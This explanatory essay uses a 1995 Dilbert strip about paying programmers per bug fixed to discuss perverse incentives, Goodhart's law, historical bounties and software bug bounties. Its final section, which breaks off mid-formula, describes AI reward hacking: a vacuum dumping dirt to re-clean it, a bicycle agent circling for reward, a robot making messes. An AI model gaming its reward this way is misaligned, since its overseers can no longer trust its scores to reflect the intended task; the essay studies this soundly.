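# Dilbert's "I'm gonna write me a new minivan": a cartoon about rewards that backfire

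## The strip, where it came from and who cites it

*Dilbert* is an American comic strip about an engineer at a badly run technology company. Scott Adams wrote and drew it from 1989 until his death in January 2026, and at its height about 2,000 newspapers carried it. In the strip for 13 November 1995, a manager offers his programmers ten dollars for every bug they fix, and one of them decides to write enough bugs to pay for a minivan. Programmers began using the punchline as shorthand for a reward that produces more of what it was meant to get rid of.

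A bug is a fault in a program that makes it behave wrongly. Nearly all bugs are accidents. Software firms employ testers, usually in a department called quality assurance (QA), to find bugs before customers do. Programmers then fix them. The joke depends on the fact that programmers often fix bugs they wrote themselves.

The boss tells his staff that the goal is bug-free software and that he will pay a ten-dollar bonus for each bug they find and fix. The staff are overjoyed. The boss says he hopes the money will encourage the right behavior. In the last line, Wally, one of the engineers, says, "I'm gonna write me a new minivan this afternoon!" At ten dollars a bug, a $20,000 minivan would take 2,000 bugs. Two programmers quoted Wally's line word for word in 2011, one under a comment by sitaram (2011), in *Are all patches created equal?*, on the Linux news site LWN, and the other under Gunkerty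 Jeb (2011), *How Bug Bounties Are Like Rat Farming*, on the technology forum Slashdot.

The boss wants better software, but he pays his programmers for each bug they fix because he can count fixes. A measure that someone rewards in place of what they want is called a proxy. This one looks reasonable at first, since every fix removes a bug, but the boss has forgotten that his programmers can also write new bugs to fix.

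Dilbert's boss has no name in the strip, and readers call him the Pointy-Haired Boss. Adams said he left him nameless so that people could imagine him as their own boss. Wally is the office cynic, who avoids work and exploits any rule that lets him. Adams modeled him on a colleague at the telephone company Pacific Bell, which was offering a generous buy-out to its worst employees. The colleague, whom Adams considered brilliant, wanted the money, so he worked hard at being bad at his job. Wally was therefore based on a man who responded sensibly to a badly designed payment, years before anyone in the strip offered Wally ten dollars a bug.

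Adams had worked in offices himself. As Tricia Bisoux (2002) recounts in *Funny Business*, he took a degree in economics, worked at a San Francisco bank, earned an MBA in evening classes and stayed at Pacific Bell until 1995. The minivan strip ran only a few months after he left.

The story continues in the next day's strip, for 14 November. Ratbert, a rat who lives in Dilbert's house, dances on Dilbert's keyboard to make bugs for Dilbert to fix, and accidentally writes a web browser. So Dilbert, who is normally conscientious, is in on the scheme too.

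Both strips have become harder to find. Newspapers and the strip's distributor dropped *Dilbert* in early 2023 after Adams said in a video that white people should stay away from Black people, and Dilbert.com closed that March. *Dilbert search engine* (2008), a blog post with later updates, directs readers to the old site's pages in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web, but warns that the archive is slow and hard to search. It also mentions an alternative viewer that works through Reddit. Tao of Mac, a personal website, links to a fan-made archive of transcripts covering 1989 to 2023. Dilbert.com put each strip's date in its web address, so the date is the most useful thing to have when looking for a strip.

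### A reader's story, probably

Adams told a very similar story in prose in his 1996 book *The Dilbert Principle*. A commenter on The Daily WTF, a site where programmers share stories of software projects gone wrong, posted the passage from a copy on the web. In it, a manager wants his staff to find and fix bugs faster, so he offers the QA people $20 for each bug they find and the programmers $20 for each bug they fix. Adams adds in brackets that these same programmers create the bugs. An "underground economy" in bugs springs up at once. The manager reconsiders after one employee makes $1,700 (85 payments, or 17 every working day) in the first week.

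The two versions differ in who gets paid as well as in the amount. In the book the money goes to two people, so a programmer who plants a bug does best with a friendly tester to report it, and a trade develops. In the strip the same person finds and fixes the bug, so Wally needs no accomplice. That makes a better cartoon, and it is the sort of cut one would expect from a cartoonist fitting an anecdote into three lines of dialogue.

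The anecdote may have come before the strip. According to the book, the chapter that contains it originally ran in the Wall Street Journal on 22 May 1995, almost six months before the strip. If the newspaper version included the bug story, Adams knew the story well before he drew Wally's reaction to the bonus. But books often expand the articles they are based on, so he may have added the anecdote later.

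Adams's working habits make the link plausible, since a story about a bug bonus is what one would expect to find in his mail from readers. He began printing his e-mail address in the strip in 1993, and readers wrote back asking for more about business and technology. In June 1996, in Salon's *A Scud missile to send at your boss*, he said the share of such strips had risen from about 20 percent to about 80. By then he was getting 300 messages a day. When the interviewer asked whether leaving Pacific Bell had cut him off from his material, he said he might have seen one or two absurdities a day in an office, and "Now I see a hundred a day."

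But the strip may also have come before the story. According to the *Dilbert* entry in the Jargon File, a long-running dictionary of programmers' slang, Adams often said that whenever he invented a management blunder, his correspondents soon told him it had really happened or sent him something worse. A reader could have seen the strip in November 1995 and written in with the $1,700 story in time for the book. Adams did not mention the bug strip in the Salon interview, and without a statement from him, we can only infer that the strip came from the story. The inference is fairly good, and it would be much stronger if the May article turned out to contain the anecdote.

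It is unclear whether the anecdote is true. One commenter on The Daily WTF had heard it several times from different people, each claiming it had happened to them. Another had been hearing variations for at least 20 years and wondered if it had ever been more than a story. Similarly, Adams told Salon that so many readers had said he must secretly work at their company that the claim had become "like an urban legend." The reader who sent him the bug story may have witnessed it, or may have been repeating something programmers had told each other for years. Adams gives a specific figure, $1,700, but doesn't name the company.

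### From office walls to comment threads

Adams told Salon that he wrote his strips with a view to what readers would want to do with them, such as sending one to a boss. Years later he told Bisoux that he got many reports of managers who had canceled a program after an employee showed them a *Dilbert* cartoon mocking the same idea. In the uses of the minivan strip with known dates, by contrast, programmers are talking to other programmers, mostly about somebody else's company.

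The sequel caught on in print first. The Jargon File has an entry for "rat dance", which it traces to Ratbert's performance in the strip of 14 November 1995. The entry appears in a copy of The Jargon File (1996) dated 24 July of that year. The Jargon File's *Revision History* records that MIT Press printed that version in September 1996 as the third edition of *The New Hacker's Dictionary*, so the bug-bonus story reached a reference book within a year.

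The term had already changed meaning, however. In The Jargon File's *rat dance* entry, it means a bout of programming whose results look coherent but have little to do with the original goal. The joke in this definition is about random typing, and the bonus comes up only in the explanation of the phrase's origin and in a closing remark that too many programmers recognize the "perverse incentives" of Dilbert's workplace from their own. A perverse incentive is a reward that encourages the result it was meant to prevent, so whoever wrote the entry understood the point of the strip.

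The minivan itself appears in December 1998, on a mailing list for people who worked with IBM's midrange computers. One member had described a former client, a medium-sized consulting group that introduced a year-end bonus out of goodwill, based partly on how well employees documented and fixed bugs in their own programs. The member reported "about a ten-fold increase" the next year. Another member, who signed as blair (1998), replied that this was like the *Dilbert* strip in which the boss offers $10 a bug and Wally goes off to write himself a minivan.

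The comparison is apt, but the tenfold rise is weak evidence that anyone did what Wally did. The figure is second-hand, with no company name or count. The rise could also have an innocent explanation. The bonus rewarded people for documenting bugs as well as fixing them, so programmers who used to correct small mistakes quietly now had a reason to write each one down. Bug reports could have risen tenfold even if the software had no more bugs than before. Both things may have happened, and the story doesn't show how much each contributed to the increase.

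By 2009 programmers could cite the punchline without explaining it. In *Yet another experiment in motivating people to find and fix bugs* (2009), Raymond Chen, a Microsoft programmer who had worked on Windows for many years, assumed that everybody had heard of a project where managers paid testers to find bugs and programmers to fix them. Without high ethical standards, he wrote, such a plan can turn into what *Dilbert* fans know as "I'm gonna write me a new minivan". He then described a variation he had tried on his own code. The two-payment plan is the one in Adams's book, but Chen's name for it comes from the strip. Chen may never have read the book, since the plan was also circulating without it, but programmers had come to remember the strip and the two-payment plan as a single story.

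The same thing happened on LWN in July 2011, in a discussion of how to value patches, the small changes that developers submit to the Linux kernel. This is the most interesting of the uses with a known date, because no bonus was at stake, only a number beside a developer's name. A reader called sitaram objected to giving people credit for bug fixes unless the bugs were someone else's or had been in the code for a long time. Otherwise, a developer could submit faulty code one day and ten fixes the next, and earn a score of ten. A second reader recalled a Scott Adams book in which a firm paid both testers and programmers, and a black market in bugs formed. A third linked to the Ratbert strip as the related comic. A fourth said the strip from the day before it was the one that had stuck, and quoted Wally.

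That September, Slashdot users discussed an article that compared bug bounties, which are payments for each bug that someone reports or fixes, to breeding rats for a reward. Most commenters thought the comparison was nonsense. One simply posted Wally's line and a link under the heading "ObDilbert", short for "obligatory Dilbert". The strip was apparently already a standard reference in discussions of paying for bugs.

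The comments on The Daily WTF give the best idea of how widely people knew the strip. They are undated, but respond to a story that had appeared in print as Visual Studio Magazine's *The Defect Black Market* (2008), about a company that offered the tester and the programmer $10 each for every bug. At least ten commenters brought up *Dilbert*, and several complained that they had already read the story there. They remembered the idea, but hardly any of them got the wording right. In one version Wally is going to "code me a mini-van after lunch". In another he plans to write himself a Winnebago, and the man who remembered it that way said he'd had the cartoon pinned up in his office for years.

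These mentions all come from programmers. The strip fits Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a reliable guide once people are pressed to meet it, but no academic paper on the law has turned up that cites the strip. No AI paper citing it has turned up either, although AI researchers have written a lot about systems that earn their rewards in much the way Wally planned to earn his. Lectures on Goodhart's law may use the strip, but slides and course notes are hard to search.

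## Why paying for each fix produces bugs

The flaw in the boss's offer is easiest to see as bookkeeping. The number of bugs in a program goes up when programmers write new ones and down when they fix old ones:

bugs tomorrow = bugs today + bugs written − bugs fixed

The boss wants the program to have few bugs tomorrow, but he pays $10 for each bug fixed. Suppose the program has 500 bugs this morning. If Wally fixes 20 of them and writes none, 480 are left tomorrow and the boss owes him $200. If he writes 20 new bugs and fixes those instead, 500 are left and the boss still owes him $200. Each of these write-and-fix loops earns Wally $10 and leaves the program no better.

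Rearranging the equation shows what the boss is buying:

bugs fixed = fall in the number of bugs + bugs written

The boss pays $10 for each existing bug that his programmers fix, which is what he wants, but he also pays $10 for each new bug that they write and then fix. This would matter little if they wrote bugs only by accident, at a rate that depended on how careful and how rushed they were, but the bonus gives them a reason to write more.

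Wally plans to earn his $20,000 minivan this afternoon, which means writing and fixing 2,000 bugs. If he works for four hours, he has 7.2 seconds for each one. Nobody could do that by hand, but a small script could, by repeatedly breaking and restoring a line of code. At one bug every ten minutes, he would make $60 an hour on top of his salary, or $240 an afternoon, and have his minivan in about four months.

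An unchanged program is also the best result the boss can hope for. Wally spends his afternoon on planted bugs instead of the 500 original ones. If he misses 1 percent of the 2,000 he planted, the program ends the day with 20 more bugs than it had in the morning. If the boss cancels the bonus while 300 planted bugs are still in the code, Wally no longer has a reason to remove them.

### When planting a bug pays

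A programmer who cares only about money will plant a bug when

payment > cost of writing and fixing it + (chance of getting caught × penalty)

Suppose Wally takes two minutes to plant and fix a bug and values his time at $30 an hour, so the work costs him $1. Suppose also that each planted bug has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting him fired, and that losing his job would cost him $5,000. The risk then costs him $5 per bug. His total cost is $6 and the boss pays him $10, so he makes $4 per bug. If the chance of being fired doubled to 1 in 500, the risk would cost him $10 and he would lose $1 per bug, so he would be better off doing his job.

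In a real office, the chance of getting caught would probably rise with the number of bugs. A programmer who fixes two extra bugs a week looks diligent, while one who fixes 2,000 in an afternoon will have to explain himself. So one would expect a bonus like this to lead programmers to add a few extra bugs more often than enough to buy a minivan. Conscience could also deter them. Raymond Chen's remark that such plans need high ethical standards amounts to hoping that programmers would rather give up $10 than feel like cheats. In the two-person version in Adams's book, there is also a risk that the accomplice talks.

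The scheme fails the way it does in the strip only if three things are true at once. First, the workers must control the supply of whatever they are paid to remove. Programmers do, because they write the code. If the bonus covered only code from another company, Wally could not earn it by writing bugs himself.

Planted bugs must also look accidental. Programmers have an unusual advantage here, because even good ones write plenty of bugs by accident. Wally can say that he made a mistake, which is a harder excuse to use for a man who sets fires in order to put them out and has to explain why he had petrol.

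Finally, adding a bug must cost the programmer nothing. If the boss took back $10 for each new bug, writing a bug and then fixing it would earn nothing.

### Which law is it?

There are several names for this kind of failure, and people often use them interchangeably, but they don't mean quite the same thing.

Goodhart's law began as a remark about British monetary policy. The economist Charles Goodhart made it in a 1975 paper, republished as Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*. The British authorities had changed their approach to managing money in 1971, and he described the results as "troublesome and at times unhappy". Thomas and Uminsky (2020) explain in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* that central banks in several countries were trying to control inflation at the time. The banks targeted measures that had moved steadily with inflation, and in most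 cases the relationship then broke down. Goodhart's general claim was that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once people try to use it for control.

The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its popular form in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Most programmers know this version, and it seems to describe the strip well. The boss made the number of fixes a target, and by the afternoon it was worthless as a measure.

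One could object that the boss didn't spoil a good measure, because counting fixes was always a silly way to judge software. A team that fixes 50 bugs a month may be worse than a team that fixes 10, since it had 50 bugs to fix.

The objection is right about comparing teams but too strong about following one team over time. If a team writes about 30 bugs a month by accident, then 50 fixes in a month reduce the total by 20, and 60 reduce it by 30. The count is a good guide as long as the team writes bugs at a steady rate, but the bonus changes that rate. Steele (1999) makes a similar point about economic statistics in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, saying that the law concerns regularities that are real but depend heavily on the institutions of the time. Here, the regularity depended on nobody in the office gaining by writing bugs.

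The objection is stronger against Goodhart's own wording, which requires an *observed* regularity. The boss has only assumed that more fixes mean better software, so Strathern's version fits the strip better.

Campbell's law fits the strip even better. According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the social scientist Donald Campbell seems to have found the problem before Goodhart did. Campbell wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. Both things happen in the strip. The count of fixes becomes meaningless, and the programmers stop improving the software. Campbell had public statistics in mind, but his reasoning doesn't depend on scale, so it also applies to a bonus in one office.

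"Perverse incentive" is the plainest label and the easiest to justify, because it applies whether or not the measure was ever any good. In Manheim's example, a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so starts grading students on how many questions they ask. The students then ask pointless questions, and everyone learns less.

Paying for each fix can do harm even when programmers don't cheat like Wally. *Dilbert* shows people gaming a measure, which *Goodhart's Law in Software Engineering*, a programmer's newsletter, calls the weak version of Goodhart's law. In the strong version, even completely honest pursuit of a measure does harm if it goes far enough. An honest programmer paid $10 a fix would still have reason to correct twenty spelling mistakes rather than one fault that destroys customers' data.

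### Four ways for a measure to fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort these failures into four kinds. They call whoever sets the measure the regulator, and anyone else whose actions affect it an agent. The bug bonus can illustrate all four:

- Regressional: choosing the highest scores also selects for whatever separates the score from the goal, such as luck. If the boss promotes the programmer with the most fixes, he may get the one who happened to receive the easy bugs.
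- Extremal: a relationship that holds at ordinary values breaks down at extreme ones. Twenty fixes a week may be better than ten, but 2,000 in an afternoon means that something has gone wrong.
- Causal: the regulator's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. The boss could do this by marking bugs as fixed himself.
- Adversarial: an agent with different goals breaks the link.

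Wally is plainly adversarial, and his behavior almost perfectly fits a narrower category that Manheim and Garrabrant call a normal cobra effect. The regulator offers an incentive, so the agent cares about the measure as well as its original goals. Wally, who already wanted an easy life, now also wants a lot of fixes. The agent then changes another factor that affects the measure, one the regulator had overlooked or assumed to be constant. In the strip, that factor is the number of bugs written, which the boss treated as fixed but Wally can raise whenever he likes.

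An honest programmer who chooses to fix the spelling mistakes falls into a related category, the non-causal cobra effect. He responds to the same incentive, but only by choosing among bugs that already exist.

Manheim and Garrabrant warn that their categories don't match what Goodhart and Campbell originally discussed, since neither man stated his law formally. So the strip can be a very good example of a cobra effect but only a fair example of what Goodhart meant in 1975.

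### Cobras and rats

The cobra effect takes its name from a story about colonial India. The British, alarmed by the number of cobras in Delhi, offered a bounty for dead ones, and people began breeding cobras to collect it. The story usually ends with the government canceling the bounty and the breeders releasing their snakes, which leaves Delhi with more cobras than before. Similarly, if the boss canceled his bonus with 300 planted bugs still in the code, he would be left with more bugs than before.

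The story is probably false. The Week's *Cobra skin and rat tails* (2019) notes that there is little historical evidence for it, and Unintended Consequences' *The Cobra Effect Redesigned (Examples & Antidotes)* reports a search for original documents that found none. The most detailed investigation is Friends of Snakes Society's *How a 19th-Century Colonial Rumour Became an Economics Lesson*. The society, an Indian conservation group, isn't neutral, because it wants people to stop using the term "cobra effect", but it cites its archival sources carefully.

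Madras began paying two annas for each venomous snake in 1872 and paid for more than 1.25 million in a year. The rumor had appeared by 1873, when a newspaper reported an allegation that people were breeding cobras for the money, but doubted it because there were so many wild snakes to catch. In 1877 the Bombay government argued that higher rewards would encourage breeding, but cited no case of it. It asked the Bombay Natural History Society about the matter in 1887. The society's secretary called breeding for the reward "highly improbable" and said that, as far as he knew, cobras had never bred in confinement. He thought the rumor came from people who collected wild eggs and kept them until they hatched.

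Sir Joseph Fayrer, a medical adviser to the British government on India, wrote in 1891 that breeding venomous snakes "would never pay" because they take so long to grow. Planting a problem to collect a reward is worthwhile only if the reward exceeds the effort. Wally meets that condition because he can write a bug in two minutes, whereas raising a cobra takes years.

The belief survived anyway. In Hansard (1907), the record of debates in the British Parliament, an MP assumes, without offering evidence, that snake charmers were breeding snakes for rewards. The Friends of Snakes Society found no record of a breeding operation or a prosecution. The lack of records doesn't prove that nobody ever bred a cobra for money, but the evidence for this famous example is weak.

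The evidence for the Hanoi rat story is much better. In 1902 the French colonial authorities, afraid of plague, paid about a penny for each dead rat. City officials didn't want thousands of carcasses at city hall, so they asked for only the tails. In the French colonial archives, the historian Michael Vann found daily counts of the rats killed, one of which passed 20,000. He then searched for other records for about six years, as he explains in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* (Gilbert, 2018). About three months into the program, the authorities noticed live rats without tails near the city. They found rat farms in the suburbs, and later a trade in rats from across northern Vietnam.

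Each of these tricks has an equivalent in software. Farming rats is like writing bugs in order to be paid for fixing them. Cutting off a tail and releasing the rat is like marking a bug as fixed and leaving it in the program. The rats are the best historical parallel for Wally, although the records are incomplete, as Saigoneer's *The Great Hanoi Rat Massacre* points out, and it's hard to know how many of the tails came from farms.

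### Rewarding A while hoping for B

Twenty years before the strip, the management scholar Steven Kerr published a paper called "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B". One of his examples was universities, which hope for good teaching but reward research. He blamed such mistakes partly on managers' fascination with objective criteria, like the number of bugs fixed, which Dilbert's boss uses to decide what to pay.

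Wally's case is worse than that of Kerr's professors, though. A professor who neglects students to write papers still produces research that somebody may want. Wally's 2,000 fixes are worth nothing, because they only repair bugs he created himself.

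## What happened when firms paid for bugs

The most detailed account of a company trying the boss's plan is the Defect Black Market, a story that Alex Papadimoulis, publisher of The Daily WTF, told in his Visual Studio Magazine column. The chief technology officer of a midsize warehousing and transportation company in Northern California wanted better logistics software. For every bug found and fixed, the company would pay the tester and the programmer $10 each.

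On the first day, people did their usual work and earned $30 to $40 each, for three to four bugs. On the second day, the testers double-checked every test, the programmers worked through lunch, and the average rose to $50. Everyone worked even harder on the third day. By the fourth, the bugs were running out. The testers repeated their tests and found only a handful of problems, while the programmers kept reloading the list of unassigned bugs to grab anything that appeared.

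At lunch that day, one of the programmers went out with a tester instead of his usual teammates. Within minutes, almost all the other programmers had found testers to eat with. When they came back, the programmers stopped looking for bugs to fix and started writing new features and reorganizing old code. Small, obscure bugs in the new work were quickly found by the testers and fixed by the programmers. Average earnings for the day were $120, for twelve bugs each.

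A programmer called Damon held out at first, but changed his mind when he saw his colleagues getting away with it and bragging. A tester told him that at least eight tests would fail if he left part of an address check unfinished, which he could do by writing "or" instead of "and". The company counted each failed test as a bug, so that one wrong word would earn him and the tester $80 each, and a second error would bring that to $140. Damon took a walk around the office to think about it, and heard from another programmer that the bonus was ending after five days.

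In the strip, Wally both finds and fixes the bugs. The Defect Black Market shows why having someone else find them may not be enough to prevent cheating. A second person is a useful check only if he has a reason to say no, and this company paid both people for the same bug, so each planted bug earned the pair $20. The tester even made cheating more profitable, because he had the test scripts and could tell Damon which mistakes would fail the most tests, while Wally would have had to guess.

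The plan worked for about three days, and some commenters on The Daily WTF thought the company had got a bargain. One suggested opening the market whenever there were more than 50 outstanding bugs and closing it when there were none. But that would give staff a reason to let the number rise above 50. It would be safer to pay only for bugs listed before the company announced the bonus, since nobody could have planted them to earn it, but then the testers would have nothing to earn.

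It's hard to know how much of the story is true. Papadimoulis doesn't name the company or give Damon's surname, and he says the scheme lasted five days but that Damon gave in on the sixth. Readers got $100 and a T-shirt for each of their experiences that the column printed, so they had a reason to send in good stories whether or not they were true. Like the $1,700 anecdote and the 1998 mailing-list story, this one is more useful as an illustration of how such a plan could fail than as proof that one did.

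### Making the programmer pay

In the 1990s, the programmer Raymond Chen tried an experiment with his own money. Whenever he fixed a bug in his code, he paid the tester who had found it. If he and a tester had agreed to plant a bug, they would have made no money overall, because Chen would have lost exactly what the tester gained.

Chen now had a different temptation, which was to dismiss reports as invalid or not worth fixing and keep his money. He liked to think he decided on technical grounds, but he didn't rely entirely on his own honesty. The testers could see his decisions and reopen any report he had dismissed unfairly. He also paid more for better bugs so testers wouldn't spend their time on trivial ones.

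He paid a few dozen rewards on what he called a small project. He didn't say whether the testers found more bugs than they would have without the rewards. He had also volunteered to pay, whereas a manager who made every programmer do the same would be fining them for their mistakes. A commenter on The Daily WTF suggested something close to this, with programmers paying testers $10 for each bug and testers paying the company $100 for each one they missed. Another replied that it would work until everybody quit "in protest over being fined for being human".

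Fines can also make the software worse. In Joel on Software's *Measurement* (2002), the programmer and entrepreneur Joel Spolsky argued that many firms reward Wally's behavior without offering a bonus. They favor programmers who write a lot of code and fix a lot of bugs, so the best way to get ahead is to write buggy code and then fix it. But he concluded that "you can't win" by penalizing programmers for creating bugs either, because they will hide them or avoid telling the testers about new code.

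Spolsky was drawing on Robert Austin's book *Measuring and Managing Performance in Organizations*. Austin uses the term "measurement dysfunction" for what happens when people work to improve a measurement instead of the thing it is meant to track. He thinks this is inevitable unless managers can supervise everything their staff do, which they almost never can. One of Spolsky's examples is the computer maker Gateway, which withheld monthly bonuses from support staff who spent more than 13 minutes on a call. To get customers off the phone, staff pretended the line was faulty, hung up, or sent out new parts and even new computers.

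A fine for each new bug would make it unprofitable to write bugs and then fix them, but the boss can only fine people for the bugs he hears about. The person who knows most about a bug is often the one who would be fined for it. Hidden bugs are also worse for customers than Wally's, because Wally has to fix his before he gets paid. One commenter on The Daily WTF imagined testers offering to record bugs in a "secret defect database" for a small fee.

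Spolsky's "You can't win" seems too strong. He supports it with an argument and some anecdotes, and Chen's scheme avoids part of the problem Spolsky describes. Chen's testers earned money by exposing his bugs, so he couldn't easily hide them, although he could still have kept quiet about new code.

### Paying people who didn't write the code

Another solution is to pay outsiders. In 1995, the year of the strip, Netscape offered cash and merchandise to people who reported security bugs in a test version of its Navigator 2.0 web browser, according to *Lawyers, Bugs, and Money* (Fisher, 2021). The idea gained popularity nine years later, when Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began paying $500 for each critical security bug.

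*A Market-Based Approach to Software Evolution* (David Bacon, Yiling Chen and colleagues, 2009) lists Mozilla's conditions for paying for a bug. The bug had to be new and present in the latest supported version of the software. The person reporting it must not have written the faulty code, reviewed it or contributed to it in any other way. Excluding reviewers was sensible, since a reviewer could approve a line he knew was wrong and report it later. But a programmer could still tell a friend where to find a bug in his code, as in the Defect Black Market, with the friend taking the tester's role.

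In September 2011 Stephen Dubner, co-author of *Freakonomics*, told a security conference in San Francisco that Johannesburg had offered a reward for dead rats and that people had started farming them. The article that Gunkerty Jeb submitted to Slashdot compared this to bug bounties. Its author asked whether researchers were breeding bugs in the lab for money, answered "Yes, yes they are", and said this was a good thing. It isn't clear how much of the comparison came from Dubner.

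The Slashdot readers' main objection was that security researchers don't write the software they examine. "Anyone can breed a rat," one wrote, but only a product's developers can put a bug in it. The article's author later added that researchers "aren't introducing the bugs into the software, of course". Another reader pointed out that a bounty pays for each bug only once. If a city paid for only one gray rat, the farmers would have to breed a new color to be paid again. A third searched for news of the Johannesburg bounty and found that the city had a rat problem, but no sign that it had paid for rats.

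Wally's trick works only for people who can create more bugs, as a rat farmer breeds more rats, and most outsiders can't. A few readers defended the comparison with rat farming, saying that researchers "farm" bugs by running software through large numbers of tests, but those tests reveal bugs that already exist.

Open-source software is a partial exception, because outsiders can offer changes to the code. Firefox is open source, so someone could at least try to plant a bug in it, although the first reader to object said that he couldn't breed one into it. Mozilla had relied on outside contributors from the beginning, so it needed a rule against paying people for bugs they had written themselves more than most companies did.

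The same reader wondered whether a company's developers might plant bugs for outside researchers to find and then split the money with them, but doubted that this would work for long. No documented case of an insider planting a bug for a bounty has turned up. The closest is a fraud at HackerOne, a company that runs bounties for other firms. Vice reported that an employee copied other people's bug reports and submitted them to customers under the name "rzlr", and that some customers paid. Techzine's *Bug bounty platform employee dupes customers* dates the fraud to June 2022 and explains that the employee's job was to review reports. The employee stole credit for real bugs and didn't plant any. The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring, because a well-planted bug looks like an ordinary mistake.

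### What Google got for its money

If outsiders can't create bugs, higher rewards should get a company more of what it wants. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) tested this at Google. In July 2024 Google raised the maximum reward for bugs in its most sensitive products from $31,337 to $101,010, but left rewards for the least sensitive ones unchanged. The researchers compared the 18 months before the increase with the six months after it. They counted 957 bugs from 487 people, leaving out duplicates and anything Google's reviewers didn't consider a security vulnerability. For comparison, they used two other Google bounties whose posted rewards hadn't changed.

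| | Bugs per month, before | Bugs per month, after | Average payment, before | Average payment, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All bugs | 35.4 | 48.3 | $1,507 | $4,175 |
| Most sensitive products | 0.33 | 3.33 | $7,417 | $16,626 |
| Reports of exceptional quality | 1.5 | 5.7 | $5,064 | $11,567 |
| Comparison programs | 14.9 | 16.5 | $1,783 | $3,142 |

Average payments rose by 177 percent and the number of bugs by 37 percent, so doubling the payments was associated with about 20 percent more bugs. The increase was much larger for the bugs that Google most wanted. In the most sensitive products, people found about six bugs in the 18 months before payments rose and 20 in the six months after. Experienced researchers found more of these valuable bugs, and a small group of very productive newcomers joined them.

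The overall rise may not be due to the rewards. The researchers found no statistically significant jump in the monthly count in July 2024, and no statistically significant increase in how fast it climbed after that. Google launched a separate bounty for its cloud products that October. When the researchers left cloud bugs out, the overall rise disappeared, but valuable bugs still became more common. All the authors had ties to Google, and their results are hard for anyone else to check because the data is private.

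Even so, this is much better evidence than any of the office stories, and it suggests that the bounty did roughly what the company hoped. Google's reviewers judged each bug and paid more for serious ones, whereas Dilbert's boss paid a flat $10. Because bounty hunters generally couldn't add bugs to Google's products, a rise in the count was more likely to come from harder or better searching. The rise doesn't prove that fewer bugs were left, since Google's own programmers kept writing new code.

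### Bugs that don't exist

Outsiders may not be able to plant bugs, but they can report bugs that don't exist. This became a serious problem for curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, which started its bounty in 2019. When Daniel Stenberg, who founded and leads the project, tallied the results in *curl bug-bounty stats*, curl had received 477 reports and paid out $84,260. Only 73 of the reports, about 15 percent, described real vulnerabilities.

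During 2025 the curl project received a growing number of worthless reports written with AI. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg (2026) announced that the program would stop on January 31, 2026. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project explained that the money gave people too much reason to invent problems and that their reports had overloaded the developers.

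Curl didn't knowingly pay for invented bugs, but AI had made reports so cheap to write that people could profit from sending them anyway. Suppose a report costs ten cents to produce and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of earning $500. A thousand reports would cost the sender $100 and bring in $500 on average. If each takes half an hour to check, curl's developers would spend 500 hours to find one bug. Unlike Wally's boss, who paid for useless fixes, curl mainly lost time reading useless reports.

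In February, Stenberg wrote in *curl security moves again* (2026) that the number of reports had fallen substantially. He wasn't sure why, because curl had also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub, and the senders might not have found the new address. In March curl went back to HackerOne, still without rewards. This was a rough test of that explanation, and the junk reports didn't come back. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026), reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and the share describing real vulnerabilities had recovered to 15 or 16 percent. Nearly all reporters were using AI, but most reports were now very good.

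Better AI tools probably explain some of the improvement. But Google had the opposite experience later that year while still offering money. According to *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (Markovic, 2026), Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty on October 1. That bounty was one of the two comparison programs in the study by Wang and colleagues. Google blamed a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid, and promised an update in early 2027. People submitting reports had access to similar tools in both cases, so the money probably made a difference, although the two programs cover very different software.

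Curl, at least, didn't need to pay for real bugs. In October, Stenberg wrote in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that the next release would fix 22 vulnerabilities, nearly a third as many as the bounty had produced by his earlier tally.

Companies that want to keep paying can ask for better evidence. Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs* reports that Google paid out a record $17.1 million in 2025, then began to favor short reports with "concrete proof that a bug exists", including a way to reproduce it. A made-up bug can't be reproduced, and a reviewer can run the demonstration instead of reading pages of plausible argument.

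## The same fault in AI systems trained on rewards

In 1995, the year of the strip, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig published the first edition of *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, which became the standard textbook in its field. They warned that if you judge an automatic vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it cleans up, a clever one might bring in a load of dirt each morning and quickly remove it. In the second edition, published in 2003, the machine instead cleaned up the dirt, dumped it on the floor and cleaned it up again. Wally plans to do the same with bugs, though there is no sign that Adams knew of the textbook's example or that Russell and Norvig knew of the strip.

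In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm described a real case of this fault. They used reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by giving it numerical rewards for what it does, to teach a simulated rider to balance a bicycle and steer it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the system for riding toward the goal but didn't penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around the starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. On a circle with a 30-meter radius, the rider gets up to 60 meters closer to the goal in one half of each lap, which earns a reward, and moves the same distance away in the other half without penalty.

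Researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when an AI system scores well on its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for cleaning up messes, it may make more messes to clean up, and if it is rewarded for not seeing any messes, it may close its eyes.

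The payment rule determines which of those ways to cheat is worthwhile. Dilbert's boss pays his programmers for each bug they remove, so they gain by making bugs. If he paid for software that looked free of bugs, they would gain by hiding them.

### Charging for the ride back

Randløv and Alstrøm had a good reason to reward progress. A system that earns nothing until it reaches the goal may wander for a very long time before it learns anything. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell, the textbook author, worked out how to pay for progress safely. The designer first gives every state of the world a score, Φ, such as how close the bicycle is to the goal. Whenever the system moves from a state s to a state s′, it receives an extra payment of

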